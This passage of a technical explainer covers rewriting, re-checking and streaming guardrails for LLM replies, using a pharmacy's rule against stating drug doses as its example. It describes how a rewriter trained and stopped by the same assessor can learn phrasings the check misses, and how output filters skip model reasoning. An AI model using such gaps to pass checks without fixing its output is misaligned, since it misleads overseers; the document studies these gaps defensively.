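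*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) says a model can identify a span by copying out the text with tags around the span, quoting the span, or giving its position. But models tend to correct typos and capital letters as they copy, so a quotation may not match the original. They also can't count reliably, so the positions they give are unreliable. A quotation can be ambiguous if the same words appear more than once. In "Take one in the morning and one at night", the quotation "one" could refer to either occurrence of the word.

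The pharmacy can avoid most of these problems by having software number the sentences and asking the model to list the numbers of those that should change. Inserted numbers can interfere with how a model reads a text, but a short reply needs only a few.

Later work has focused on the rewriting step. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained models on writers' edits to judge writing quality. The models reached 74% accuracy on the paper's benchmark, but the edited text was still far from expert quality. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) found that language models often scatter many edits through a text and change its meaning, whereas people tend to make self-contained edits that preserve it. They trained a model to suggest sentence-level edits that a user can accept or reject one at a time. Several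 rounds of these edits made arguments nearly as appropriate as a full rewrite did. The pharmacy could then accept an edit that removes "50 mg" and reject one that drops the seizure warning.

The choice of rewriter also affects how much the text changes. *AraDetox* (2026) tested the removal of offensive language from Arabic posts and found that Gemini tended to rewrite conservatively, while GPT more often elaborated on the original. They preserved the meaning about equally well. The pharmacy would probably want the conservative rewriter, because any sentence a model adds about tramadol is medical advice that no pharmacist has read.

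### Replacing only the most suspect tokens

Lek and colleagues used LLaDA-Guard to locate and replace individual tokens. The guard hides one token at a time and measures how far its "unsafe" score *s* falls:

$$\Delta_i=s-s_{-i},$$

where *s*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the score with token *i* hidden. A large fall marks a suspect token. The guard then hides the most suspect tokens and fills the gaps with text that fits the label "safe". A separate guard, Qwen3Guard, judges the result. The process repeats until Qwen3Guard accepts the text or the editor has used up its budget of tokens.

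The experiment rewrote users' prompts, not models' replies. The share of unsafe prompts that became "safe" rose from 37.6% at the smallest of five budgets to 60.7% at the largest, and each increase in the budget helped less than the one before. At the largest budget, the rates on the three datasets were far apart:

| Prompts | Converted to "safe" |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 99.0% |
| ToxicChat | 55.0% |
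| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 17.0% |

These three figures average 57.0%, not 60.7%, so at least one of the published numbers appears to be wrong. The spread matters more than the average. XSTest's prompts are short, which may explain why changing a few tokens was nearly always enough there.

Better detection did improve the result in this experiment. Lek and colleagues also tried choosing tokens by how much attention various guards gave them, with LLaDA-Guard still filling in the replacements. At the smallest budget, these alternatives converted between 10.9% and 21.3% of prompts, compared with 37.6% for hiding tokens one at a time. Chakrabarty and colleagues may have seen no such difference because their writers judged whole paragraphs, while a guard's classification can depend on a few words.

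A rewrite can be judged "safe" and still be useless. In one example, the system changed "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" to "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". Replacing just three words turned the request into a different question. The researchers measured how often the judge accepted a rewrite, but not how much of the original request it preserved, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

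The method would leave a gap in the tramadol reply's sentence "Don't take more than … in 24 hours", and almost anything that fits there is another amount. A rewriter that can rephrase the whole sentence can more easily avoid giving an amount.

### Small models that correct larger ones

An operator can also train a separate model to correct replies. In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained a 250-million-weight corrector to combine and edit several drafts from a 62-billion-weight model. On a test of grammar correction, it raised the large model's score from 59.9 to 62.5. However, with 1,000 training examples the corrector's output was worse than the large model's own, and it needed about 10,000 to match it.

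Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, applied the idea to helpfulness and safety. Their training examples each consist of a question *q*, an original answer *y* and a corrected answer *y*′. GPT-4, a Llama 2 model and human annotators wrote the corrections, and left answers alone if they already met the standards. The corrector first practises copying answers unchanged. It then learns to correct them by minimising the average of

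$$-\log \mu(y'\mid q,y),$$

where μ is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer. The weights of the *upstream model*, the one that wrote the original answer, don't appear in this formula. The same corrector can therefore work with any model whose text the operator can read.

Ji and colleagues tested one corrector, with 7 billion weights, on 11 upstream models. On average across two sets of safety questions, it improved harmlessness by 23.8% and helpfulness by 21.9%. The 68.9% helpfulness gain in the paper's abstract is an average over tests of empathy and reasoning. On one set of safety questions, the corrector made Llama 2 70B's answers 6.6% less helpful. It improved GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5% and harmlessness by 26.9%. When GPT-4 instead criticised and revised its own answers, helpfulness improved more, by 26.6%, but harmlessness improved less, by 15.3%.

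Training Aligner takes the same amount of compute however large the upstream model is, but every correction requires running a second model. Aligner processes every answer and determines how much to change without a separate trigger, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. The pharmacy could keep its own trigger and send only flagged replies to the corrector.

Some newer correctors are closer to an output rule. The one in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) receives the definition of a risk along with the conversation. It returns an empty string if it finds no harm and a corrected message otherwise. The model sometimes added an explanation, so the developers had to ask it to put tags around the corrected message. Without the tags, a customer might see the explanation too, such as a note about which dose was removed.

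*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) compared some of these correctors by how often automated judges preferred the corrected answer to the original, and granite-aligner won on nearly every benchmark. A judge's preference doesn't show that a correction removed a particular kind of content, so the pharmacy would still need its own test.

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects one sentence at a time. The upstream model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the upstream model continues from the corrected version. If the corrector removes "50 mg every six hours" from the tramadol reply, the upstream model is less likely to go on to write "That makes 200 mg a day".

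With a 2-billion-parameter corrector revising the output of Llama 2 70B, the paper reports net win rates of 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness. A net win rate is the share of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the share it lost. Both figures come from one favourable setting, seven rounds of correction. With fewer rounds, harmlessness was usually worse than without the corrector, and its net win rate was −32.7% after two. Helpfulness peaked at 76.1% after three rounds and fell to 9.9% after ten. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to an unstable evaluation method, and the fall in helpfulness to overly long answers.

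Speed is a clearer advantage. Stream Aligner took 20% less time per token than Aligner, whose delay before the first token was ten times as long because it has to wait for the whole answer. But the operator needs a model that can continue a partly written reply, which some vendors don't offer. Sending sentences early also means the operator may have to withdraw text that the customer has already seen.

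### Matching the action to the severity

An operator can use different actions for different violations. *Carolina Guide*, the university policy assistant, corrects minor violations and rejects drafts with major ones. Its developers don't define "minor" or "major", and their description of the architecture mentions only refusals. In a 30-query test, the system refused 12 of 14 unsafe requests and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones, but the developers didn't measure corrections separately. *RAIL Guard* has three possible actions for an agent's tool calls: allow, warn and block.

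The costs from the previous section suggest where to draw the line. Let *L* be the harm that a refusal does by removing the rest of the answer. If a reply really does state a dose, refusing is better than editing when the expected harm from a failed edit is greater than *L*:

$$(1-r)\,C_{\text{miss}}>L.$$

With *r* = 0.9 and *L* = 10, the software should refuse if a dose that gets through would do more than 100 units of harm. It should edit the text for an ordinary adult dose, rated at 50 units, and refuse for a baby's dose if the pharmacists rate it at 500. A better rewriter with *r* = 0.99 raises the limit to 1,000 units, so the software should edit even for the baby's dose.

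*L* is far higher in an emergency, such as when a customer has taken too much tramadol and the draft tells them to call an ambulance. The pharmacy therefore needs a second fixed message for emergencies, telling the customer to get urgent medical help.

### When to use a fixed edit

A fixed edit is better when pharmacists can write a replacement that is true wherever the software might put it. They can read every replacement in advance, and the same draft always gets the same result. A fixed edit also takes almost no compute to run and can't add a made-up claim about a medicine.

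Having a model rewrite the text works better when the dose is mixed with content worth keeping or spread over several sentences, as in "The tablets are 50 mg. Two of those every six hours should be enough." Neither sentence has an obvious replacement on its own. The operator then has to check that the rewrite has removed the dose and kept the rest of the meaning.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) combines the two methods to prepare training data. Scripts fix capital letters, commas and word limits, while GPT-5 handles disclaimers and the choice of language. The researchers instruct GPT-5 to find the first character that breaks the requirement, leave everything before it identical, and change only what is necessary after it. If an example still fails after ten edits, they discard it. The pharmacy has to reply to every customer, so it would send the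 fallback refusal, probably after fewer attempts.

For the dose rule, the software could use the template when a sentence states only a dose. When the sentence also contains a warning or a reason, a model could rewrite that sentence while the software copies the others unchanged. Pharmacists could reduce how much the model has to rewrite by writing a standard warning for each high-risk drug, such as "Too much tramadol can cause seizures. Never take more than your prescriber told you to." The software would insert this warning whenever it removed a sentence about tramadol's maximum dose.

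## Checking the rewritten reply

A *re-check loop* runs the trigger again on each rewritten reply and rewrites the reply again if the trigger still fires. The loop can show that the trigger no longer fires, but the reply may still give the dose in words the trigger doesn't detect, and the rest of the reply may have got worse.

### How PolicyMem scores a reply

Bei and colleagues' system, PolicyMem, runs such a loop with a separate score for each policy. It stores each policy as a *subspace*, a flat region through the origin, like a plane but with 8 dimensions, in a 256-dimensional space. A language model encodes the policy's text, and a trained network converts the result into eight perpendicular directions that define the subspace. The same language model encodes the customer's question together with the reply, and a second network converts that result into a vector *z* of length 1.

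A policy's score is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on the policy's subspace. If the columns of *U*<sub>*p*</sub> are the eight directions for policy *p*, the score is

$$e_p=\lVert U_p^{\top}z\rVert^{2}.$$

The score is 1 if the arrow lies inside the subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to it.

Suppose there were only four dimensions and *z* = (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1). If the first two axes define the dose policy, its score is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. If the last two define a policy against quoting competitors' prices, its score is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26. Real subspaces can overlap, so a reply can score high on several policies at once. In a sample of 400 unsafe cases, the policies that applied had an average score of 0.618, and the other policies averaged 0.098.

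The assessor condenses the scores into seven numbers, including the highest, the second highest and the average. A language model then chooses "safe" or "unsafe" from these numbers, without seeing the text again. If the verdict is "unsafe", the software looks up the wording of the policies that scored highest and gives it to the rewriter:

$$y_{t+1}=R(q,\,y_t,\,F_t).$$

*R* is the rewriter, *q* is the customer's question, *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the current version of the reply and *F*<sub>*t*</sub> is the text of those policies. The assessor then scores the new version in the same way.

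This formula stops using the original draft after the first round. If the first rewrite of the tramadol reply omits the seizure warning and still contains a dose, the second rewrite starts from a text without the warning. The pharmacy can avoid this by giving its rewriter the original draft every time.

### What the assessor accepted and what outside judges accepted

Bei and colleagues counted how many rewrites the assessor accepted. They also had two outside models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, score each rewrite from 1 to 4 on safety, on how much legitimate information it kept, and on how well it helped with the harmless part of the request. A rewrite passed if it scored at least 3 on every criterion that applied.

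| Judge | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyMem's assessor | Safe after one rewrite | 99.1% |
| PolicyMem's assessor | Safe within three rewrites | At least 99.9% |
| o3 and GPT-5.2 | Safe, informative and helpful after one rewrite | 76.8% |

The average scores show where the other 23% failed. The table compares PolicyMem's rewriter with three untrained models and a rewriter trained on GPT-4o's examples.

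| Rewriter | Safety | Information | Helpfulness | Passed on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.92 | 3.67 | 2.46 | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on GPT-4o's examples | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with PolicyMem | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

The average safety score was 3.98 out of 4. A failing score is 1 or 2, so at most about 1% of the rewrites can have failed on safety, and nearly all the failures must come from lost information or poor help. Training with PolicyMem raised the small model's safety score by 1.39 points and its helpfulness score by 0.58, but the model kept slightly less legitimate information than before.

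The assessor and the outside judges largely agree about safety, but the assessor doesn't measure the other two qualities. It could accept every reply from a rewriter that answered every flagged question with "I can't help with that". The outside judges' instructions are to give a blanket refusal 1 out of 4 for helpfulness whenever safe help was possible.

### When the trigger grades its own work

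PolicyMem's assessor also helps train the rewriter. For each flagged reply, the rewriter produces several versions, and the one the assessor rates safest becomes a training example if its rating is high enough. In a second stage, the rewriter learns to prefer higher-rated versions over lower-rated ones. The same assessor then determines when the loop stops and produces the 99.1% figure, so none of these steps will reveal any kind of unsafe reply that it misses.

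Suppose the pharmacy's trigger doesn't recognise "a capful" as an amount. During training, one version of a reply says "Take a capful before bed", and the trigger rates it as safe, so the rewriter may learn to write that way. In live use, the loop stops as soon as the rewriter produces "a capful", and the pharmacy counts the reply as repaired.

More rounds can make this slightly worse. Suppose each rewrite has an 80% chance of being clean, a 15% chance of containing a dose that the trigger detects and a 5% chance of containing one that it misses. With one attempt, the trigger accepts a rewrite for 85% of flagged replies. With up to three independent attempts, it accepts one for 99.7%. But the share of flagged replies that reach customers with a dose in them also rises, from 5% to 5.9%, because each retry is another chance to write a dose that the trigger misses.

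PolicyMem received a high safety score from two outside judges, o3 and GPT-5.2. This suggests that any problems its assessor missed did little harm on these benchmarks, though the judges may also have missed problems. The acceptance rate alone would be weak evidence of safety.

Xu and colleagues warned in 2020 that if researchers test a chatbot with the same classifier that filters its replies, "it will appear to be perfect". If they use a different classifier, much of the result depends on how similar the two are. Xu and colleagues recommended human judgement for such systems, and had three people judge each reply in 180 conversations where users had tried to provoke the chatbot. People accepted 55.0% of the replies without a filter and 87.2% with one. A filter trained on provocations of this kind raised the figure to 94.4%.

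If a rewriting loop stops only when the judge approves, every answer it returns will count as compliant. In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2027) had one model answer questions designed to draw out stereotypes, a second judge the answers against 15 fairness guidelines, and a third revise them until the judge approved them, with no limit on rounds. They tried all eight ways of assigning GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to the three roles, with 262 prompts each. Every setup reached 100% compliance, which shows only that the loop always ended.

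The amount of revision depended heavily on the judge. With Claude writing the answers and GPT revising them, a Claude judge found 445 violations across all rounds and never needed more than 10 rounds for a prompt. A GPT judge found 1,763 and needed 144 rounds for one prompt. Both setups count as fully compliant, although the judges clearly applied different standards.

### Repairs that break something else

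Parziale and colleagues let the loop repeat partly because a single revision may leave some violations in place or introduce new ones, but they didn't measure how often this happens. Some evidence comes from tests of *ConWriter* (2026), a system that writes long stories and checks them for consistency. In those tests, GPT-5 sometimes corrected the reported errors but missed the required length. The pharmacy's rewriter could similarly replace a dose with a long explanation and push the reply over a word limit. The pharmacy should therefore run every trigger on the rewrite, including those for rules the draft had obeyed. This also helps to catch rules that undo each other.

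Even perfect feedback doesn't guarantee a successful repair. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with requirements that a program could check, such as an exact word count together with certain phrases. After each draft, the program reported every remaining error, and the model had up to eight revisions. A draft succeeded only if it met all the requirements. Averaged over three kinds of task, success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size was a poor predictor of success, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 75.8% of tasks and the much larger Qwen3 32B on 56.0%.

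Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, repeated an earlier draft exactly. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier exchanges from the prompt, two small models became far more likely to write something new on the next attempt, but their final success rates rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 percentage points. If the pharmacy's rewriter returns a text it has already tried, the software may as well send the fallback refusal or switch to another model.

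Repeated revision can also lead a model to break a requirement it can still state. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models by having them repeatedly improve research proposals that had to obey fixed constraints. For most models, more than half of these runs ended with a proposal that broke a constraint the model could still state correctly. So even if a rewriter can repeat the dose rule, that is little evidence that its fifth version obeys it. This is another reason to allow few rounds of revision.

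### Changes nobody asked for

A rewrite can follow every rule and still differ from the draft in ways that matter. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured such side effects using 64 texts, with 32 rewriting goals for each. Each goal was to change three of four attributes (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length) and leave the fourth alone. Formulas measured all four, so the results didn't depend on a judging model.

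The researchers treated the requested change and the actual change as vectors in a four-dimensional space. They divided the length of the sideways part of the actual change, meaning the part perpendicular to the requested change, by the length of the whole actual change. The result is 0 if the change is in exactly the right direction and 1 if it is entirely sideways. The median for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models, was 0.718. Since 0.718² + 0.696² ≈ 1, the typical rewrite moved slightly further sideways than in the requested direction. Some of the sideways movement comes from changing the three requested attributes in the wrong proportions, but some is plainly unrequested. For example, when asked to make a text harder to read without changing its formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too.

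Telling a model to change nothing else didn't solve the problem. Choosing the best of several attempts helped more, and with four attempts the median for the small Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.673. The pharmacy could generate four rewrites and, of those that pass the trigger, send the one closest to the draft, although this also creates four chances for the trigger to wrongly pass a rewrite. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

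Small changes of tone can also affect a model that checks the text. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) paired each claim from a set of scientific papers with a table or figure that supported it and an altered version that refuted it. A language model told to preserve the meaning reworded the claims in five ways, and 11 other models judged whether the evidence supported them. Each model judged every claim ten times, and the share of "support" verdicts served as its confidence.

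Correcting grammar or improving fluency had little effect. A more cautious tone raised all 11 models' confidence in the claim, even when the evidence refuted it. In those cases, confidence rose by 2.4 to 9.0 percentage points. Accuracy was mostly unaffected because their confidence was usually close to 0% or 100%, so a shift of a few points rarely crossed the 50% line. With a threshold as low as the 2.2% calculated earlier for light edits, a shift of that size could decide whether a trigger fires, though nobody has tested this with dose triggers.

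Part of the shift may reflect real changes in meaning. The rewriting model sometimes put "roughly" or "about" in front of an exact figure, which makes a claim harder to refute. Four researchers checked 282 of the reworded claims and judged that 81.8% had kept their meaning, but they often disagreed about which ones had not. Wu and colleagues still found the shift after removing rewrites that hedged a number or a comparison. A pharmacy's rewriter would make a similar change if it softened "Never take more than your label says" to "It's generally best to follow your label". Neither sentence contains a dose, so the trigger would pass both.

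### A rewrite that passes and misleads

Suppose a customer writes that their doctor has just halved their dose of bisoprolol, a heart medicine, from 10 mg to 5 mg. They have only their old box of 10 mg tablets and want to know what to take tonight. The model drafts this:

> Don't follow the label on your old box, because it still shows your previous dose. Take half a tablet tonight, and ask us for a new label tomorrow.

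The trigger flags "half a tablet". The rewriter has instructions to replace a dose with advice to follow the label or ask the pharmacist, and it produces this:

> Follow the dose on your label tonight, and ask us for a new label tomorrow.

The new reply contains no amount, so the trigger passes it. But the customer's only label lists 10 mg, and following it means taking twice the dose the doctor now wants. A fixed template that mentions the label could cause the same mistake. The rewriter should have kept the first sentence and told the customer to call the pharmacist before taking tonight's tablet.

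Several checks would catch the error or rule out related ones.

| Check | Result for this rewrite |
|---|---|
| Software compares words such as "don't", "never" and "only" in the draft and the rewrite | "Don't" has disappeared |
| Software confirms that sentences without a dose are unchanged | The first sentence is missing |
| A model lists the draft's instructions that contain no amount and looks for each in the rewrite | The instruction to ignore the old label is missing |
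| A model looks for contradictions between the rewrite, the draft and the customer's message | "Follow the dose on your label" contradicts the draft |
| Software looks for drug names and numbers that weren't in the draft | Nothing new |
| Software runs the triggers for all the other rules | No violations |

The first two checks take little compute but will also flag harmless rewording, so they should send the rewrite to a judging model instead of triggering an immediate refusal. The contradiction check works only if that model is given the draft and the question. The judge in Parziale and colleagues' system is given neither the question nor any earlier version, and it would probably approve advice to follow a label.

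### Independent judges and human readers

The rewriter can learn to pass any check that the loop uses to accept a rewrite, or pass it by chance, without fixing the reply. The pharmacy therefore needs at least one judge that is not used to train the rewriter or stop the loop. This judge should receive the question, the draft and the final reply, and should preferably be a model from a different family.

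*REINS* (2026), which describes a method for steering models towards refusing harmful requests, is a good example to follow. GPT-4o-mini judged the original results, so the researchers had two other models judge the same outputs. All three sets of judgments supported the same conclusion, but the models disagreed on 16.83% of the outputs. Experts then reviewed every disagreement and a 10% sample of the cases where the models agreed, which is necessary because three models can make the same mistake.

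An independent judge has faults too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the same judge gave noticeably different safety verdicts when researchers reworded its instructions without changing their meaning. The pharmacy should keep the judge's instructions the same when comparing two rewriters, or it may mistake the effect of a stricter prompt for a worse rewriter. Judges can also be too lenient. In Kruthof's study, people who didn't know how the proposals had been produced found more broken constraints than the judging model had.

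Human readers are most useful for finding errors that no automatic check was designed to catch. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a set of indirectly worded messages about self-harm, used language models to rewrite forum posts and automated checks to filter the results. Two of the researchers reviewed 270 rewrites that had passed and estimated that 10.1% failed to preserve how serious the situation was. They agreed only modestly about which ones, so a single reader would not have been enough.

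Two pharmacists could do the same with a random sample of rewrites that the loop accepted, reading each one beside the question and the draft. They should first look for any remaining dose, then ask whether a customer would do anything differently after reading the rewrite, apart from getting the dose elsewhere. By the rule of three, a sample of 300 with no failures would put the failure rate below about 1%. If they find failures, the pharmacy can use those replies to improve the trigger or the rewriter, but it then needs a fresh sample to test the change.

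## Applying rules in a live conversation

Most chat applications *stream* a reply, showing the text as the model writes it. This leaves little time to apply an output rule. Once the pharmacy's assistant has shown "The usual adult dose is 50 mg every six hours", software can change the text, but the customer may already have read the dose. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) therefore has the software check each piece of text before sending it and withhold any piece that would complete a forbidden pattern.

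The pharmacy can check the whole reply before showing any of it, hold back only the newest text, or show everything and withdraw it if the rule fires. The table is for a 600-token reply, written at 60 tokens a second, that states a dose at token 100. It leaves out the time spent checking and rewriting.

| Method | Wait before any text appears | Can the customer see the dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply first | 10 seconds | Only if the trigger misses it |
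| Hold back the newest 50 tokens | About 0.8 seconds | Only if the trigger misses it or needs more than 50 further tokens to recognise it |
| Show the text and check at the end | None | Yes, for about 8 seconds |

The *hold-back window* is the stretch of generated text that the software checks before showing it to the customer. The customer waits 0.8 seconds once, then the text appears at the usual speed. The overhead is mostly extra computation. Checking a 600-token reply after every 50 tokens takes 12 checks, and a guard that rereads the reply from the beginning each time processes 3,900 tokens instead of 600.

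The model doesn't have to pause for the checks. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back one short piece of text, usually a sentence, and checks it while the model writes the next. In the paper's simulation, an average reply had 16 pieces of about 10 tokens each, and a check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to the reply. Running the checks while the model wrote added only 36 milliseconds, at writing speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because every check except the last finished before the next piece was ready.

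A window also limits what a rewriter can change. Suppose the reply begins "The tablets are 50 mg", continues with three sentences about storage, and ends "Two of those every six hours should be enough." By the time the last sentence completes the dosing instructions, the first is already on the screen. The software can still replace the last sentence, but it can't reorganise the answer.

When the rule fires, the stream pauses for the rewrite. A 20-token replacement takes a third of a second at the same speed, and every failed attempt adds another third. The model may meanwhile have written "That makes 200 mg a day", so the software has to either check that sentence too or, as in Stream Aligner, have the model continue from the corrected text.

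### Withdrawing text that the customer has seen

Algolia, a search company whose customers can build chat agents, uses the third method. Its output check runs after the stream has finished. If the reply matches a forbidden category, the service sends a final event, and the customer's browser or app replaces the whole answer with a fallback message. If the application doesn't handle the event, the original answer stays on the screen.

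DeepSeek's chatbot app made this kind of withdrawal widely known in January 2025. Users reported that the app would begin answering a question on a subject that the Chinese government censors, then replace the answer with a short message declining to discuss it. The sudden change suggests that a separate filter checked text the model had already written. Users had time to read some of the answers, and could tell from the replacements which subjects the filter covered.

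A pharmacy that withdrew doses this way would draw attention to them. A customer who sees "50 mg every six hours" vanish may remember the number better than one who reads it in an ordinary paragraph, and may not know whether the pharmacy removed it because it was wrong. Withdrawal makes more sense for a rule about tone or competitors' prices, where seeing the text for a few seconds does little harm.

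### Why a verdict on half a sentence can reverse

A check on unfinished text can be wrong even when the trigger works perfectly. Suppose the assistant writes "500 mg three times a day is what you wrote, and I can't tell you whether it's right." The first six words look like a violation, but the full sentence falls under the pharmacy's exception for amounts the customer has already given. A sentence can also look acceptable at first and end in a violation, as in "The dose is on your label, and for most adults it's 500 mg."

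Patterns have the same problem with single words. Frost's example is a pattern for the whole word "color", which matches when the text so far ends in "color" and stops matching if the next character is an "s". The pharmacy's regular expression would match "Take it with 2 g" as two grams, although the next characters might be "lasses of water". Frost's software acts on the text it has, so it would block at "2 g". Waiting for one more character would prevent this mistake, but for the sentence about 500 mg the software would have to wait for several more words.

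Many streaming guards check the next token before they flag a reply. The streaming guard in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, flags a reply only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. This removes isolated errors, but "500 mg three times a day" would look like a dose for many tokens in a row. Some guards also can't withdraw a flag. Once HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, flags a reply, it treats the reply as unsafe whatever comes next. For the dose rule, the pharmacy would do better to wait for the end of the sentence, which takes a fraction of a second.

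### Guards that judge partial replies

A streaming guard needs training examples that show where a reply becomes unsafe. The Qwen team found these points automatically. Several models completed each opening of an unsafe reply. The team marked the opening's last token as the start of the violation if at least 85% of the completed replies were unsafe or controversial and a judging model also classified the opening as unsafe on its own.

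*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) drops the second condition. Its guard, StreamGuard, learns to predict how harmful a reply's possible endings are on average, much as ProbGuard does. It can therefore give a high score to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions appear.

The table shows average F1 on the same six English test sets.

| Guard | Weights | What it reads before deciding | Average F1 |
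|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | The whole reply | 83.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | The reply so far | 80.4% |
| StreamGuard | 8 billion | The reply so far | 81.9% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | The reply so far | 83.6% |

So judging partial text lowered the Qwen team's score by about three points here, and newer guards have recovered some or all of that loss. HaloGuard's figure is somewhat inflated because *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) chose its thresholds on these test sets and designed part of its training data around errors an earlier version had made on them. Choosing the thresholds on one half of each set and testing on the other gave 83.3%, but this doesn't correct for the training data.

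F1 doesn't measure whether a guard fires in time. On 813 unsafe replies, StreamGuard fired by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases, fired later in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream's figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. But this measure counts any early flag as on time, including one on the first word, before any unsafe content appears.

Lenin and colleagues found that a guard can appear fast by classifying the question instead of the answer. In their first training set, 98% of unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard rarely needed later tokens to classify them. They tested it on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same question, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply,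 which would sometimes have happened if it had been classifying the replies badly. On the harmful replies, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

They then trained a copy on matched pairs and, as a compromise, averaged its weights with those of the original. In an earlier round, using the retrained copy alone raised recall from 47.6% to 72.6% on replies that turned harmful partway through, but lowered average F1 on the six test sets from 81.0% to 76.3%.

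This makes other reports of early detection harder to interpret. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that reads the protected model's activations. It reports that, of the unsafe replies the guard detected, 86.3% were flagged within the first 10% of their tokens. The guard may recognize harm quickly, the replies may have been harmful from the start, or the guard may be reacting to the question. PGuard adds less than 2.5% to the running time of a model with 122 billion weights, but a pharmacy that rents its model can't use it because the guard needs access to the activations.

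Checking whole sentences looks like a good compromise. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. Qwen3Guard-Stream's averages, calculated from the published results, are 69.6% and 9.3%. Yu and colleagues built one of the five sets themselves, in the same way as SentGuard's training data. Without that set, the detection rates are 90.7% for SentGuard and 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

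A guard that predicts where a reply is heading works well with a rule that stops the reply, but less well with a rule that edits text. If the guard fires at "The usual adult dose is", the rewriter has no dose to remove, and the sentence might have ended with "on your label". The pharmacy could use the prediction to decide when to hold back more text, then run its ordinary trigger on the finished sentence. For either guard, the pharmacy should write its own pairs of replies to the same question. For "How much amoxicillin should I take?", one reply would give a dose and the other would say "Please ask the pharmacist".

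### What current products do with streamed text

Many products can block a streamed reply, but editing one is harder. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a beta feature that can block or rewrite a reply. If an operator sets up any output check, the gateway rejects requests for streamed replies. The pharmacy could use this feature to rewrite replies, but its customers would wait 10 seconds for a long answer to appear.

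The gateway described in API7's *Guardrail Behavior* can mask text in a streamed reply. It holds back either the full reply or a window of it, depending on the kind of check. By default, it blocks replies that exceed its 256-kilobyte buffer, but the operator can choose to release them unchecked.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models, by default buffers and checks one or more chunks before sending them. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. That is shorter than many sentences, at roughly 12 tokens, or 0.2 seconds at the speed above. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which connects Kong's gateway to Amazon's checks, lets the operator choose how much text to collect before each check and uses 50 tokens as its example. A smaller buffer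 allows violations to be detected sooner but requires more checks.

Anthropic's own filters only stop the text. According to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, when the filters detect a policy violation, the application receives the text generated so far and a "refusal" code, but no message for the user. If a pharmacy's application didn't handle this code, a customer might see an unfinished sentence about tramadol.

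Products also differ in what happens when the check itself fails. Databricks blocks the reply, while Algolia lets it through. For a dose rule, blocking is safer, as long as the customer gets a message with instructions for reaching the pharmacist.

Output checks often don't cover a model's reasoning. Databricks doesn't send reasoning to its evaluator, and API7's gateway doesn't scan the reasoning that a model generates. The pharmacy shouldn't show the reasoning to customers, since it may contain the dose that the rule removes from the answer.

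Rules can't edit some parts of a conversation. Anthropic's models return their reasoning in "thinking blocks", which an application may send back with the next request. Anthropic signs the exact text of each block, so any edit makes the signature invalid. API7's gateway therefore forwards the block unchanged even when a masking rule matches something in it. A blocking rule still works, because it rejects the whole request.

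### Which version goes into the history

A language model usually has access to earlier turns only because the application resends them with each new message. After a rewrite, the pharmacy has to decide whether to resend the model's draft or the text the customer read.

Suppose a customer asks how to take tramadol. The model drafts "The usual adult dose is 50 mg every six hours", but a rule rewrites the draft, and the customer reads "The dose to take is on the label of your medicine." The customer then asks, "Can I take twice that tonight?"

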